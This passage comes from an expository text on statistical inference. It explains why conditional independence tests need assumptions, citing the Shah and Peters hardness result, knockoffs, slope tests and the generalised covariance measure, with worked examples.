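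The method requires knowing the joint distribution of the inputs, which is hard to know for photographs. Correlated inputs also weaken the method. If two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and the analyst treats them alike, each must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own knockoff, so the model can barely distinguish the two.

### Why every test needs an assumption

An input $X$ is conditionally independent of the outcome $Y$ given the other inputs $Z$ if knowing $X$ adds no information about $Y$ once $Z$ is known. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that nobody can test this without further assumptions when $Z$ is continuous. If a test produces false positives at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution with conditional independence, it also detects any real dependence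 at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even if the data are bounded.

The difficulty is that $Z$ could contain hidden information about $X$. Suppose the digits of $Z$ after the ninth decimal place encode the value of $X$ almost exactly. Someone who knows the code can then read $X$ from $Z$, so $X$ itself adds almost nothing, but the digits look random to anyone else. A finite dataset in which $X$ seems to matter could therefore have come from a distribution in which $Z$ already determines the answer, and a test that is valid for every possible code can never reject.

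The same obstacle applies to tests of slopes. If $Y$ is conditionally independent of $X$ given $Z$, then $f_0$ does not depend on $X$, so its mean squared slope and its average slope in $X$ are both zero. A test that is valid for every distribution with a zero slope would therefore be a valid test of conditional independence, and could not detect a nonzero slope.

Every useful test must exclude some distributions. Horel and Giesecke assume that $f_0$ has several well-behaved derivatives, which rules out a function that decodes the tenth decimal place. Knockoffs require a known input distribution, and Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable when the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known. If $Z$ takes only a few values, the analyst can run an ordinary independence test within each group of observations that share a value of $Z$.

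Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is easier to judge. It predicts $X$ from $Z$ and $Y$ from $Z$ with any regression method, multiplies the two residuals for each observation, and checks whether the average product is far from zero. The false-positive rate is approximately right in large samples if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. The test can still miss a dependence. For example, if $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is standard normal and independent of $Z$, the average product is zero even though $X$ determines $Y$.
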